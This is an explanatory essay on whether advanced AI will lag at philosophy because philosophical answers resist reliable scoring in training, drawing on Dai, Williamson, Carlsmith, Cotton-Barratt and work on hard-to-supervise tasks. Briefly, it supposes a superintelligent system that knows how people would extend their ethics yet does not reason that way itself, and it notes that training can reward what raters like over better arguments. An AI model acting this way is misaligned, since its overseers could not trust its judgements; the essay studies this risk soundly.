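# Why AI may lag at philosophy, and what hard-to-measure skills mean for training advanced systems

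## The claim and what it rests on

An AI system's philosophical competence is its skill at making progress on philosophical questions, such as what makes one outcome better than another or which beings can suffer. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, argue that advanced AI will be weaker at philosophy than at mathematics, programming or science. Their reason is that developers improve AI systems largely by scoring their answers, and nobody has a reliable way to score an answer in philosophy.

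Three questions someone might ask a language model show the difficulty. What is the integral of x·eˣ from 0 to 1? Does a certain drug lower blood pressure? Is a larger population with lower welfare better than a smaller one with higher welfare?

The integral is 1. A computer algebra program returns that value in a fraction of a second, and a student can confirm it by differentiating (x − 1)eˣ. Testing the drug takes longer. Researchers give it to some patients, chosen at random, and a placebo to the rest. Some weeks later they measure everyone's blood pressure and work out whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce. A trial is expensive, and its result is sometimes misleading. But the researchers fix the method in advance, and supporters and skeptics of the drug can agree beforehand on what result would count against it.

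For the population question, suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, and the alternative is a trillion people with a welfare of 2 each, which makes their lives barely worth living. People who judge by total welfare prefer the larger population, since its total is twice as great, while people who judge by average welfare prefer the smaller. A marker can check that an answer describes these positions correctly and that its conclusion follows from its premises, and answers on both sides can pass. To mark the verdict itself, the marker would have to know which population is better, and philosophers who have spent years on the problem still disagree.

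The integral is a checkable task because a reliable procedure can mark the result right or wrong. Test suites do this for computer programs, answer keys for exams, and proof checkers for formal proofs. The drug question is also checkable, but checking it is expensive. The population question is a conceptual question. It has no accessible true answer to check against and no agreed method for settling it, although people can still make progress on it through argument.

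### The argument in four premises

1. Philosophical questions are those for which people lack a serviceable explicit method.
2. So people cannot reliably tell right answers to them from wrong ones.
3. Training improves mainly what its reward measures.
4. Skill gained on checkable tasks transfers only in part to other tasks.

Conclusion: advanced AI will be weaker at philosophy than at checkable skills.

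A serviceable explicit method is a procedure that one person can write down and another can follow to roughly the same result. Long division is one, and so is the randomised trial. Philosophers do have ways of working: they test general principles against imagined cases, draw distinctions, look for contradictions. Two competent philosophers can do all of this with the population question and finish on opposite sides. (Philosophers also dispute whether their subject really differs from the sciences in this respect.)

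The inference marked by "so" in the second premise has a gap. People who lack a method for producing something may still recognise it. A mathematician with no idea how to find a proof can check one line by line, and someone who cannot draw a hand will notice a drawing with six fingers. The argument therefore has to show that philosophy is hard to judge, and showing that it is hard to do is not enough.

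Transfer is improvement on tasks a model was not trained on, caused by training on other tasks. If transfer were complete, the lack of a reward for philosophy would hardly matter, because a model would pick up philosophical skill while practising algebra and code. With no transfer, its philosophical skill would come only from text and from people's ratings of its answers. "Only in part" covers everything between these extremes, so the argument predicts a lag but not its size, and even a lag too small to notice would be consistent with it. The argument mostly doesn't apply to philosophical work that consists of formal proofs from stated axioms, because a program can verify each step.

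### Where the argument comes from

The claim's main source is a series of blog posts by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) considered how to build "Friendly AI", a powerful system that would be safe and good for humanity. He thought its designers would have to either solve most of the open problems of philosophy or solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, well enough to program a machine to do philosophy. He thought they would have a few decades to do this. Metaphilosophy looked slightly easier to him, or at least less explored, but he was not optimistic about either.

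By 2019, when Dai published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the question had become whether a machine could learn philosophy from examples. Dai described philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering, which is close to the first premise above. He contrasted it with mathematics, where a proof ends a dispute, perhaps after another round or two to find and fix flaws. He suggested that in philosophy, no fixed number of rounds may be enough.

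Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) then compared philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators at the time produced attractive landscapes but badly deformed hands. Dai collected the usual explanations and asked which of them also held for philosophy. Philosophy resembles hands in that good examples are scarce, much of the material labeled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and the subject makes up a small share of the training data. But hands have advantages that Dai did not find in philosophy. Photographers can take more pictures of them, their anatomy is well understood, and anyone can spot a bad one at a glance.

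If this reasoning is right, image generators should have improved at drawing hands. Dai noted in a later comment that they had become much better at it, though the leading models still miscounted the fingers in a picture he tried. The improvement fits his account of hands, but it isn't evidence for the other half of the analogy, because we can learn little about a problem without easy feedback from progress on a problem that has it.

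One reader of the post pointed out that the complaint about scarce data could mean two things. There may be plenty of good philosophy that people could pick out if someone paid them to, or nobody may be able to tell good from bad reliably enough to do the sorting. Dai answered that he gave some credence to each. Money and time would solve the first problem, but the argument above depends on something closer to the second.

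*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets Dai's argument against the view of Williamson, a philosopher and logician who holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post concludes that Dai is still more likely to be correct, though not with confidence. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai for its podcast and asked whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

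### How a language model acquires its skills

The premise about reward is easiest to assess if you know the stages of training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the words that came next in the text slightly more probable. Through this process the model learns grammar, many facts and the habits of argument common in writing.

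A language model also picks up philosophy during pretraining, from sources as different as Plato and internet forums. The training procedure doesn't mark which arguments are sound, and to predict the next line of a muddled essay well, a model has to continue it in the same muddled way. Pretraining can therefore acquaint a model with many philosophical positions without teaching it which are right.

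Dai had a more specific doubt about learning philosophy by imitation. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he divided philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing how one proposes and evaluates as a result of reading and thinking. He thought machine learning might approximate evaluation fairly well. Proposing seemed much harder to learn because there are so few examples, and the inner changes harder still because they leave no direct record. A developer could train only an evaluator and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai allowed that this could work but saw no grounds for confidence in it, especially in the long run.

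Dai wrote this in 2019, and language models have since learned far more from text than most people then expected, which somewhat weakens his point about scarce examples. Philosophers also record more of their changes of mind than he suggests, in replies, retractions and second editions. His point about knowing when the imitation is good enough holds up better, because without an independent understanding of the process, nobody can tell whether a model that agrees with philosophers on familiar questions will reason as they would on new ones.

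Human-feedback training follows pretraining. People read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This works on any subject, including the population question, because a person can always state a preference. But the score measures what raters like. If they like fluent essays that treat every side fairly, the model becomes good at writing such essays, but its ability to find the better argument may not improve.

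Verifiable-reward training does not need a human rater. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result against a known answer or tests the model's code, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct results more likely. Because no person has to read the attempts, developers can repeat this on a vast scale. The integral suits this method perfectly. The drug question suits it only if a trial has already published a result that can serve as the answer key, because nobody can run a new trial for each of a million attempts. The population question does not suit it, because someone would first have to write the correct verdict into the answer key.

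### Whether philosophy comes along with other skills

A reader of Dai's post on hands asked why AI would not become competent at philosophy by default, through transfer from the existing literature together with human evaluation. Dai answered most of the reader's questions with a general reply that he was "pretty uncertain" and that this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. That is a reason for concern, which is weaker than a reason to expect a lag.

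Evolution is the only process known to have produced philosophers, and it did not select for philosophical ability. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, and a sound theory of probability did not help them have more. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* treats this as a puzzle and offers three explanations. Nearly every possible mind may have some philosophical ability, in which case AI systems can be expected to have it. Evolution may have produced the ability as a side effect of selection for something else, in which case much depends on what that was and whether training in mathematics and code selects for it too. Or humans may have been lucky, in which case there is no reason to expect the same luck again. Dai wrote that he did not know how to tell which explanation was right.

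The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the hopeful reading in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that selection for a general ability to reason gave people philosophical knowledge that had not been selected for directly, and that building a superintelligent system might do the same. Developers would also have an advantage over evolution because they can deliberately aim for clear thinking. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with one another, in which case a system that started from mistaken intuitions could remain wrong.

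Dai used the example of an idealised agent to argue that intelligence need not bring philosophical ability. The agent starts with a given probability for every hypothesis it can represent, updates these probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It could be very good at a wide range of tasks. But if its initial probabilities were badly chosen, it could never recognise the mistake, because all it does is apply them. Language models are very different from this agent, since they have absorbed what people have written about how to choose initial probabilities and can discuss the subject at length. The example therefore shows that, in theory, high intelligence does not guarantee philosophical competence, but it does not show that a trained language model is likely to lack it.

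### Weaker than its own mathematics, or weaker than people

No single unit measures skill in both philosophy and mathematics, but a system's relative skill in the two can be judged by comparing it with humans in each field. Dai made this kind of comparison for an image generator in a reply to a reader, saying that by the time human artists can paint landscapes as well as the generator, they no longer draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. For philosophy, the claim is that an AI system will rank lower among human philosophers than it does among human mathematicians or programmers.

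The relative claim is that the gap between an AI system's philosophical ability and its other abilities is larger than the same gap in people. Faster progress in mathematics than in philosophy would not be enough to show this, because people have also made slow progress in philosophy. Dai observed that humanity has worked on some philosophical problems for hundreds or thousands of years without final solutions.

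The stronger claim, that AI will be worse than humans at philosophy, does not follow from the four premises. A system could prove theorems better than any living mathematician and reason about ethics better than nine in ten professional philosophers. The relative claim would be true of this system, but it would still be a better philosopher than almost everyone. Even if training improves a system less at philosophy than at mathematics, the smaller improvement may take it past human level.

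The stronger claim requires a fifth premise, that the philosophical skill a model gets from text, raters' preferences and transfer levels off below that of competent human philosophers. Dai's doubts about imitation could support this premise if the unobserved part of philosophical thinking turned out to be indispensable and machines never developed an equivalent. Another possible ground is that a being without consciousness, having never felt pain, cannot grasp why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog takes this worry seriously but replies that models trained on human writing will probably absorb human intuitions about pain, and that if consciousness does prove necessary, people should build conscious systems to do the moral thinking. The first reply is plausible for judgements that people have already reached and written down, but less so for ones nobody has yet made. The second assumes that people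 would know how to build conscious systems and could tell when they had succeeded.

Neither ground comes close to establishing the fifth premise, and a writer can accept most of the original argument while rejecting that premise. Bentham's Bulldog does roughly this, granting that answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable" but putting the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AIs would likely come closer to those answers than humans, even if they fell short. These are one writer's estimates, not based on any measurement, but they are consistent with a lag.

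Which claim matters depends on the worry. Dai worries, among other things, that technology will keep advancing faster than philosophy, leaving people without the wisdom to handle what they have built. The relative claim is enough to raise that concern, even about systems that outdo every human philosopher. For someone deciding whether to take a moral question to a machine or to a thoughtful friend, only the comparison between those two matters.

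## Whether philosophical skill can be specified

The first premise rests on a common definition of philosophy as the set of problems that people have not learned to study formally. When they learn to study one formally, they move it into a field of its own. On this account, logic and physics began as philosophy, and neuroscience became a separate field much later.

Dai accepts the definition except for the word "formally", which could suggest formal systems with axioms and rules of inference. That would be too strict a standard, so he prefers to say that a problem stops being philosophical once people have "serviceable explicitly understood methods" for it. Under the stricter wording, history would count as philosophy, because historians don't derive their conclusions from axioms. Dai's wording excludes history because historians can write down much of what they do, such as comparing independent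 witnesses, dating the paper and ink, and asking who gained from a document.

Bertrand Russell described an older form of the idea in *The Value of Philosophy*, the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that people stop calling a subject philosophy as soon as definite knowledge of it becomes possible. Astronomy and the study of the mind were both once part of philosophy. Philosophy therefore seems to fail to find answers partly because the questions with answers are now classed as science.

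Russell added that this was only part of the truth. Some questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose or whether good and evil matter only to people, seemed insoluble to him unless the human intellect gained very different powers. A machine might have such powers even though the people training it would not.

Some of the departures from philosophy may have been changes of vocabulary. Williamson notes in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (2025) that people classed physics as "natural philosophy" until the eighteenth century, but that the word "philosophy" had a different sense then.

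### Is the premise true by definition?

If philosophy is defined as the questions that still lack a good method, it will always seem to lack one. A file of unsolved murders is similar. Detectives remove each case they solve, so the file always looks discouraging, however good they are, and it is little help in predicting whether a particular case will be solved next month. Likewise, if an AI system found a convincing way to settle the population question, people might reclassify the question as economics and go on saying that AI was weak at philosophy.

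One critic of Dai divides philosophical problems into three kinds: those that people have solved to general satisfaction, those that depend on the choice of a definition, such as "What is art?", and those that have no fully general solution. The critic puts the problem of induction in the third group, citing a theorem that no method of learning from data beats every other on all possible data. If the critic is right, we would learn nothing about an AI system from its failure to solve that problem, since nobody could do better.

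A defender of the premise can drop the definition and instead name specific questions, such as which of two populations is better, which beings can suffer, and how someone should choose when another agent has already predicted the choice. People currently have no serviceable method for answering these questions, whether or not they are called philosophy. The premise then has real content but loses its generality, because somebody might find a method for one question next year without making progress on the others.

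The length of time a problem has gone unsolved is also evidence of its difficulty. A murder that has gone unsolved for thirty years is, on average, harder to solve than one from last week, and philosophers have worked on some of their problems for two thousand years. This evidence is weaker when new tools become available, as DNA testing did for old murders. AI may or may not provide such tools for philosophy.

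Dai also suspects that the remaining problems share more than a missing method, because people seem to have a general but poorly understood way of making slow progress on confusing questions, even ones they cannot yet state clearly. If so, an AI system would need that ability, or an equivalent, to be philosophically competent. Dai allows that no method may work for every problem, but thinks people could at least learn what they have been doing.

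Williamson instead defines philosophy by the skills people acquire when they train as philosophers. In *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, published in the Norwegian journal Filosofisk supplement, he describes philosophical questions as those that can be answered better with those skills than with any available alternative. This definition leaves open how good the skills are. It also makes clear that philosophy departments teach them, mostly without an explicit method, which counts against assuming that a skill can't be trained because nobody can write it down.

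### One science among others

Dai is an exceptionalist about philosophy, meaning he thinks its methods differ in kind from those of the sciences, including mathematics. He argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that what scientists and philosophers do looks different, at least on the surface. He would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques suited both equally well.

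Williamson thinks the difference between philosophy and the sciences is much smaller. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he usually takes the alleged contrasts one at a time and argues that each misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences or is minor. By "science" he means any systematic inquiry that aims at knowledge and tries to control for error, which includes careful history as well as physics. A reviewer of his book *Doing Philosophy* observed in *New Humanist* that this view requires an unorthodox conception of both science and philosophy.

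Philosophers sit and think, while scientists experiment. In *Armchair Philosophy*, Williamson (2019) responds that mathematicians also prove their theorems without experiments, and that mathematics is the most rigorous science. A critic may object that most philosophers, unlike mathematicians, have no proofs, but proofs start from first principles that mathematicians accept without proof. Drawing on a paper Russell delivered in 1907, Williamson explains that mathematicians believe these principles because they can see that the consequences are true. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which one looks for a few simple general principles that unify many separate facts. Physicists argue for fundamental theories in this way, and Williamson thinks philosophers can too.

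Williamson also argues that philosophy makes progress, as science does. Biologists build models, simplified imaginary examples that are precise enough to calculate with, and rarely discover laws without exceptions. To understand why so many species have two sexes, a biologist can describe a species with three, set rules for mating and work out what goes wrong. Philosophers have built models of what one person knows about another's knowledge, and of how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. Computer scientists, economists and linguists now use these models, which are far better than those of 1950. Williamson concludes that philosophers underestimate their progress because they measure it in laws.

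His work on thought experiments bears more directly on AI. In a standard example, a woman looks at a clock that shows three o'clock. The clock stopped exactly 48 hours ago, so her belief that it is three o'clock is true. She has no reason to doubt it, but most philosophers judge that she does not know the time. If they are right, knowledge is more than justified true belief. Williamson used to stage such a case at his talks. He would begin by saying that he avoided PowerPoint because his only presentation with it had been a disaster, and later reveal that he had lied and had never given a PowerPoint presentation. Until then, his listeners reasonably and correctly believed that he had never given a successful one, but they did not know it, because their belief rested on a falsehood.

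The real case and the imagined one call for the same judgement. People make such judgements all the time about things that did not happen, such as what the floor would look like if they had dropped the soup. Williamson therefore holds that philosophical thinking uses the same general abilities as other thinking and requires no special faculty of intuition. If a language model acquires those abilities from ordinary text and tasks, it should be able to use them in philosophy too. This is probably the best reason in Williamson's work for expecting transfer.

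It is still a reason to expect some transfer, but incomplete transfer would be enough for a lag. Williamson himself calls philosophy a "very immature" science and thinks that argument in ordinary language plays a larger part in it than in any other theoretical discipline. These are differences of degree, but they could be enough to put AI years behind at philosophy. He also concedes that a verdict all humans agree on could be false, because an innate bias might have produced it.

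Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, replied to Williamson in *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019). He thought Williamson "mainly right" and compared philosophy at its best with theoretical physics, which works out assumptions and implications and leaves the empirical work to others. The comparison gives Williamson only limited support, because experimenters will eventually test what theoretical physicists propose, but nobody is running experiments to measure whether one population is better than another.

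Williamson and Dai are also partly talking about different things. Many of Williamson's best examples of progress come from logic, formal semantics and formal epistemology, where people have usable explicit methods. By Dai's definition, these areas have already left philosophy or are leaving it. Someone could accept everything Williamson says about them and still agree with Dai about the population question.

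### Dai's challenge

Dai's main evidence that philosophy is exceptional is that science has a mathematical idealisation and philosophy has nothing comparable. The idealisation is Solomonoff induction, a general rule for predicting observations that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Write everything observed so far as a string x of zeros and ones. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the string comes from, and give a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. Discard all programs whose output does not begin with x, and call the total weight of the survivors M(x). The probability that the next digit is 1 is then

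M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1, and x0 is x followed by a 0. Suppose that x is 010101, that a program of 20 bits prints 01 for ever, and that a program of 40 bits prints 010101 and then only ones. Both fit the evidence. But the shorter program has 2^20 times the weight, about a million times as much, so between these two the rule bets heavily on 0. If some program really does generate the observations, the rule's predictions become accurate as the string grows. No computer can apply the rule exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever print the required string. Still, it states in a few lines what it would mean to follow the evidence and prefer simple theories.

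Dai challenges anyone who calls philosophy a science to produce a similar formalism for it. Mathematics has one in axiomatic set theory. He grants that both formalisms are far from complete, but thinks they show a level of understanding that nobody has reached about philosophy. According to a comment under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, people make faster progress in mathematics and science, and find it easier to improve AI systems in those fields, because they understand them better. The comment then raises the question of why all of this works so much less well for philosophy if it is just another science.

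One answer is that understanding often comes after skill. Scientists had worked successfully for centuries before Solomonoff wrote down his rule, and few have used it since. Developers don't use the rule to teach language models physics, either. The lack of a formalism for philosophy is evidence that people do not understand it well, but an AI system might become good at philosophy before anyone understands it well.

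Asking for a formal theory of the remainder is also somewhat odd. How to learn from experience was a philosophical problem long before it was a mathematical one, and Solomonoff induction is one proposed solution. If people stop counting a problem as philosophy once it is formalised, philosophers could produce any number of formal theories and the problems still counted as philosophy would have none. Dai can reply that he is asking for a theory of what people do when they get from confusion about induction to a precise rule. Solomonoff's rule only predicts digits, and a system that ran it, like Dai's idealised agent, could never question its starting weights.

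Williamson could offer abduction as his candidate, since it too favours simple principles that fit the data. But abduction is much less help in choosing the data than in fitting a theory to them. In Solomonoff induction the string x is given, and in arithmetic everybody accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 before anyone proposes axioms. In population ethics, however, the data would be verdicts about particular cases, and defenders of rival theories disagree about which verdicts to keep.

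Thane Ruthenis attempts a more direct answer in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay published by the research group AI Impacts. Ruthenis treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a domain into concepts that describe it compactly and completely. Philosophers do this when a field is starting, which is why physicists today can mostly work without them. The essay proposes to begin by formalising the mental procedures behind this ability, which would be a real step toward what Dai wants. The account fits the birth of new sciences well but the population question less well, because the two sides of that question already share the concepts of total and average welfare and disagree about which one matters.

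### Feedback from the world

One critic of Williamson replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of his claims, and most of them still read plausibly: religion is a non-natural science, it pursues religious knowledge, it advances through the small contributions of thousands of people. The substitution is unfair to *Armchair Philosophy*, since computer scientists have borrowed the logic of knowledge but have not borrowed theology in the same way. The critic's better point is that whether the techniques that automate science will also automate philosophy depends on feedback, not on whether people classify philosophy as a science.

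An AI system that decided that 2 + 2 = 5, or that quantum mechanics was a hoax, would soon start failing at other things, but deciding that its highest duty was to spread some absurd creed might never cause it to fail at anything. People have held far worse creeds for centuries without practical failures forcing them to reconsider.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith compares philosophy with other work that is hard to check, such as forecasting the effects of a new technology. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast today, but researchers can learn which forecasters to trust by grading shorter or older forecasts. In ethics, no later event shows which answer was right. Researchers can track how moral opinion changes and where a consensus forms, but they still have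 to ask whether the consensus is right.

Even when a choice has a measurable outcome, philosophers may dispute what the outcome shows. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Players who take only that box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000. Some philosophers still defend taking both, because the contents are already fixed when the player chooses. They accept that players who take one box usually win more, but deny that winnings measure rationality. Rewarding a system for its winnings would train it to take one box without settling whether that choice is rational.

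Williamson's PowerPoint trick has the same limitation. The lecture was real, but no instrument could measure whether the audience knew anything. The only evidence was a judgement about the case, as it would have been for an imagined case.

### Learning without explicit rules

Nobody can state exact rules for telling a cat from a small dog in a photograph, and programmers who tried to write such rules had little success. Neural networks learned to do it without being given explicit rules. Engineers showed them huge numbers of photographs that people had labelled "cat" or "dog" and adjusted the networks until their outputs matched the labels.

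But nearly everyone shown a photograph of a cat will label it "cat". Philosophers give conflicting answers to the population question, so a network trained on those answers would learn, at best, what proportion of philosophers give each one.

Philosophy does have some agreed labels. Most philosophers will say that a woman who reads the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time, that a given argument uses a word in two senses, or that torturing someone for amusement is wrong. Developers could train a model on judgements like these and hope that it extends them well. Carlsmith recommends a similar approach, training on first-rate examples of human philosophical reasoning. He prefers examples in which someone has to apply a principle to a new situation, because he thinks these are more useful than the broad theoretical arguments in academic papers.

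Philosophical skill is hardest to specify for new situations. Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as extending concepts beyond the cases where people learned them, and compares the familiar cases to a model's training data. An image classifier also meets pictures that nobody has labelled, but a person can usually label them at once, so engineers can find out how well the classifier generalised. When a philosopher extends a moral principle to minds that have been copied a thousand times, there may be no agreed answer to check against. A model could have learned all the familiar cases perfectly and still extend them in many different ways.

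Without an explicit method, no one can write philosophical skill into a program line by line, but developers can still train a system to have it, provided they can label the cases that matter.

### Three standards of success

Before collecting labels, trainers would have to decide what a label records. It could record whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument is good, or whether humans would endorse the conclusion after careful reflection. This choice can matter a great deal in ethics, but it hardly matters in arithmetic, because a sound proof leads to a true result that people accept once they have followed it.

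Carlsmith uses the example of medical experiments on pigs. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a new heart valve on forty pigs and then kill them, and asks an AI system whether this is morally acceptable. Suppose also, for illustration, that the experiment is wrong but people would approve of it even after long reflection. Four possible answers would then score as follows.

| Answer | True conclusion | Good argument | Conclusion humans would endorse |
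|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, because the pigs can suffer as much as human infants, on whom nobody would allow the test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong, because killing any living thing is wrong, plants included | Yes | No | No |
| Acceptable, because the valve will save many patients and no other test would do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable, because the law allows it | No | No | Yes |

Rewarding only true conclusions would reinforce the silly answer about plants. Rewarding good arguments would favour both the answer about infants and the answer about patients, although they contradict each other. Rewarding what humans would endorse would train the system to approve of a wrong. In practice, as with the population question, markers could fill in the "good argument" column at least roughly, but not the "true conclusion" column.

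Whether to aim at true conclusions or at conclusions that humans would endorse depends on a dispute about morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, human reflection is at most a way of finding the truth, and it may have a systematic error, such as too little concern for other species. An excellent moral philosopher, human or artificial, would sometimes reach conclusions that humans would go on rejecting. Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist. On their view, a moral answer can only match some human standpoint, so the natural target is what people would endorse on reflection.

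Anti-realism makes the target look easier to reach in one respect, because what people would conclude after reflection is a fact about people. But that conclusion depends on who reflects and how. A farmer and a Buddhist monk might reason for years and still disagree about the pigs. The same person might reach one conclusion after a year of reading and another after a year of arguing with friends, and nothing would make either procedure the correct one.

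Anti-realism also weakens the case for transfer. Any intelligent species would presumably discover the same arithmetic, so training that makes a model better at general reasoning should bring it closer to correct arithmetic. But if the way humans extend their moral concepts is peculiar to humans, better general reasoning won't necessarily lead a model to extend them the same way. Carlsmith compares teaching a model to do this to raising someone in a culture. He thinks the same may apply outside ethics. For instance, when the scientific picture of the world changes, whether people keep or abandon an old concept may depend partly on their habits, and there may be no true answer about which they should do.

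### Human-like philosophy

Carlsmith avoids taking sides between realism and anti-realism by aiming for what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. This includes how people reason as well as what they conclude. People compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, trying to reach a balance that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. An AI system that did human-like philosophy would make these revisions in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

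An AI system would not have to copy people exactly. Carlsmith imagines one with a slightly foreign concept of honesty, "schmonesty", which it extends by a slightly foreign kind of reasoning, "schmilosophy". Such a system could still behave honestly in every case that matters, and even two honest people do not have identical concepts of honesty. There is less room for difference in unusual cases with high stakes, because small differences between concepts matter most in borderline cases. Carlsmith counts the question of what manipulation is among these unusual, high-stakes cases.

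He distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy well from the disposition to actually do it when the system could also reason in some other way. Developers would need a system to have both. A novelist who can write convincing arguments for a character she despises is capable of reasoning as the character does, but she reasons differently when she makes her own decisions.

Carlsmith expects capability to arrive by default in sufficiently advanced systems and worries more about disposition. He argues that a superintelligent system would be better than people at everything, including human-like philosophy, and would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but might not reason that way itself. The claim about capability is true by definition for systems that surpass people at everything, but it does not answer Dai, who is concerned about systems that surpass people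 at most things and lag at philosophy. Carlsmith partly allows for this, noting that the timing of philosophical capability could matter for the systems that come before superintelligence, and that developers may have to work specifically to get it early.

The distinction also makes poor performance harder to interpret. If a model gives a shallow answer about the pigs, it may be unable to do better, or it may have been trained to give short, cautious answers because raters like them. More capable models would help with the first problem, and different rewards would help with the second. Dai predicts a lag in capability, so shallow answers support the prediction only after someone has tried hard to get better ones and failed.

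### Weak and strong competence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, instead distinguishes two kinds of philosophical competence by the questions they cover. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can currently test, where finding a clear way to think about the question leads to better predictions. Strong philosophical competence covers all philosophical questions, including those with no apparent empirical basis, such as what moral claims are about. For example, weak competence covers whether a new AI system would do something that its users, if they were well informed, would regard as terrible. Deciding whether those users' standards are the right ones requires strong competence.

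Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to have a fair degree of weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Weak competence would be useful for many tasks, so developers would want it, and they could train for it. Researchers can build small artificial problems with known answers, hide the answers from the system, and see which training methods produce systems that reason their way to them. He makes no such prediction about strong competence. He is a little hopeful that it might develop out of weak competence, but worried that it will not.

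One reader objected that the definition of weak competence is too broad. High-energy physics and the science of consciousness both fit it, yet a system could be superhuman at both and a poor judge of what people would regard as terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training in a particular field might produce skill only in that field. He would be more impressed by a system that did well in both fields, and in perhaps three more like them, without training in any. Somebody could run that test, and success would be evidence of a general ability.

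How much of ethics falls under weak competence depends on the standard of success. If the right answer about the pigs is whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection, answering means predicting people's views, which Cotton-Barratt's category seems to include. His training method would still be hard to apply, because it needs practice problems with known answers. Researchers could use questions on which people have already changed their minds, such as slavery, and train a system to predict the later view from the earlier debate. But wars, laws and fashion influenced those changes, and nobody has observed what people would endorse after ideal reflection.

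## Whether people can tell good philosophy from bad

To train a system on labelled cases, someone must label them. The argument's second premise is that people cannot do this reliably for philosophical questions, because they cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. This is partly a claim about how well people judge, and psychologists and philosophers have gathered some evidence on it.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

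*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that do safety research, provides the most useful terms for discussing the premise. It places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

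Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a whole field is pursuing a mistaken hypothesis. Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. If a hundred markers each misjudge one essay in five, independently and at random, a majority vote will almost always be right. But if they all overrate confident essays, adding more markers will not correct the bias.

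Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Most of them accepted it without good evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think correction by experiment works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It presumably works even less well for the population question, since no experiment provides evidence about it.

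Disagreement among experts is enough to make philosophy fuzzy. Showing that it is also hard to supervise requires finding flaws in people's judgement without knowing the right answers. One way is to look for inconsistency. If people reach opposite verdicts on the same case because of something that should not matter, some of those verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Checking and finding

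The example of the mathematician who can check a proof but not find one suggests that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. In an online discussion of Dai's views, one participant proposed that this should hold in every field. It does hold for sudoku. A hard puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by making sure that each row, column and box contains every digit once.

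Another participant offered the chess question "Is this the best move?" as a counterexample. Suppose a player has thirty legal moves and a friend who can say at once whether any given move is the best. The player can find the best move by asking about each in turn, so finding it takes at most thirty times as much work as checking it. Without the friend, the player has to check a move by considering every reply to it, every answer to each reply, and so on. With thirty options at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 810,000 sequences. Computer scientists have proved that, for a version of chess that can be played on boards of any size, the worst-case time for either task grows exponentially with the size of the board.

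Philosophy might resemble chess in this respect. On this proposal, a philosophical claim is right if there is an argument X for it such that

∀X₁ ∃X₂ ∀X₃ ∃X₄ … X survives.

A philosophical argument holds up if there is a reply to every counterargument, a further reply to every objection to that reply, and so on. Checking the argument therefore means dealing with objections that nobody has thought of yet. A completed sudoku only has to obey the rules, so someone can check it without considering any other grid.

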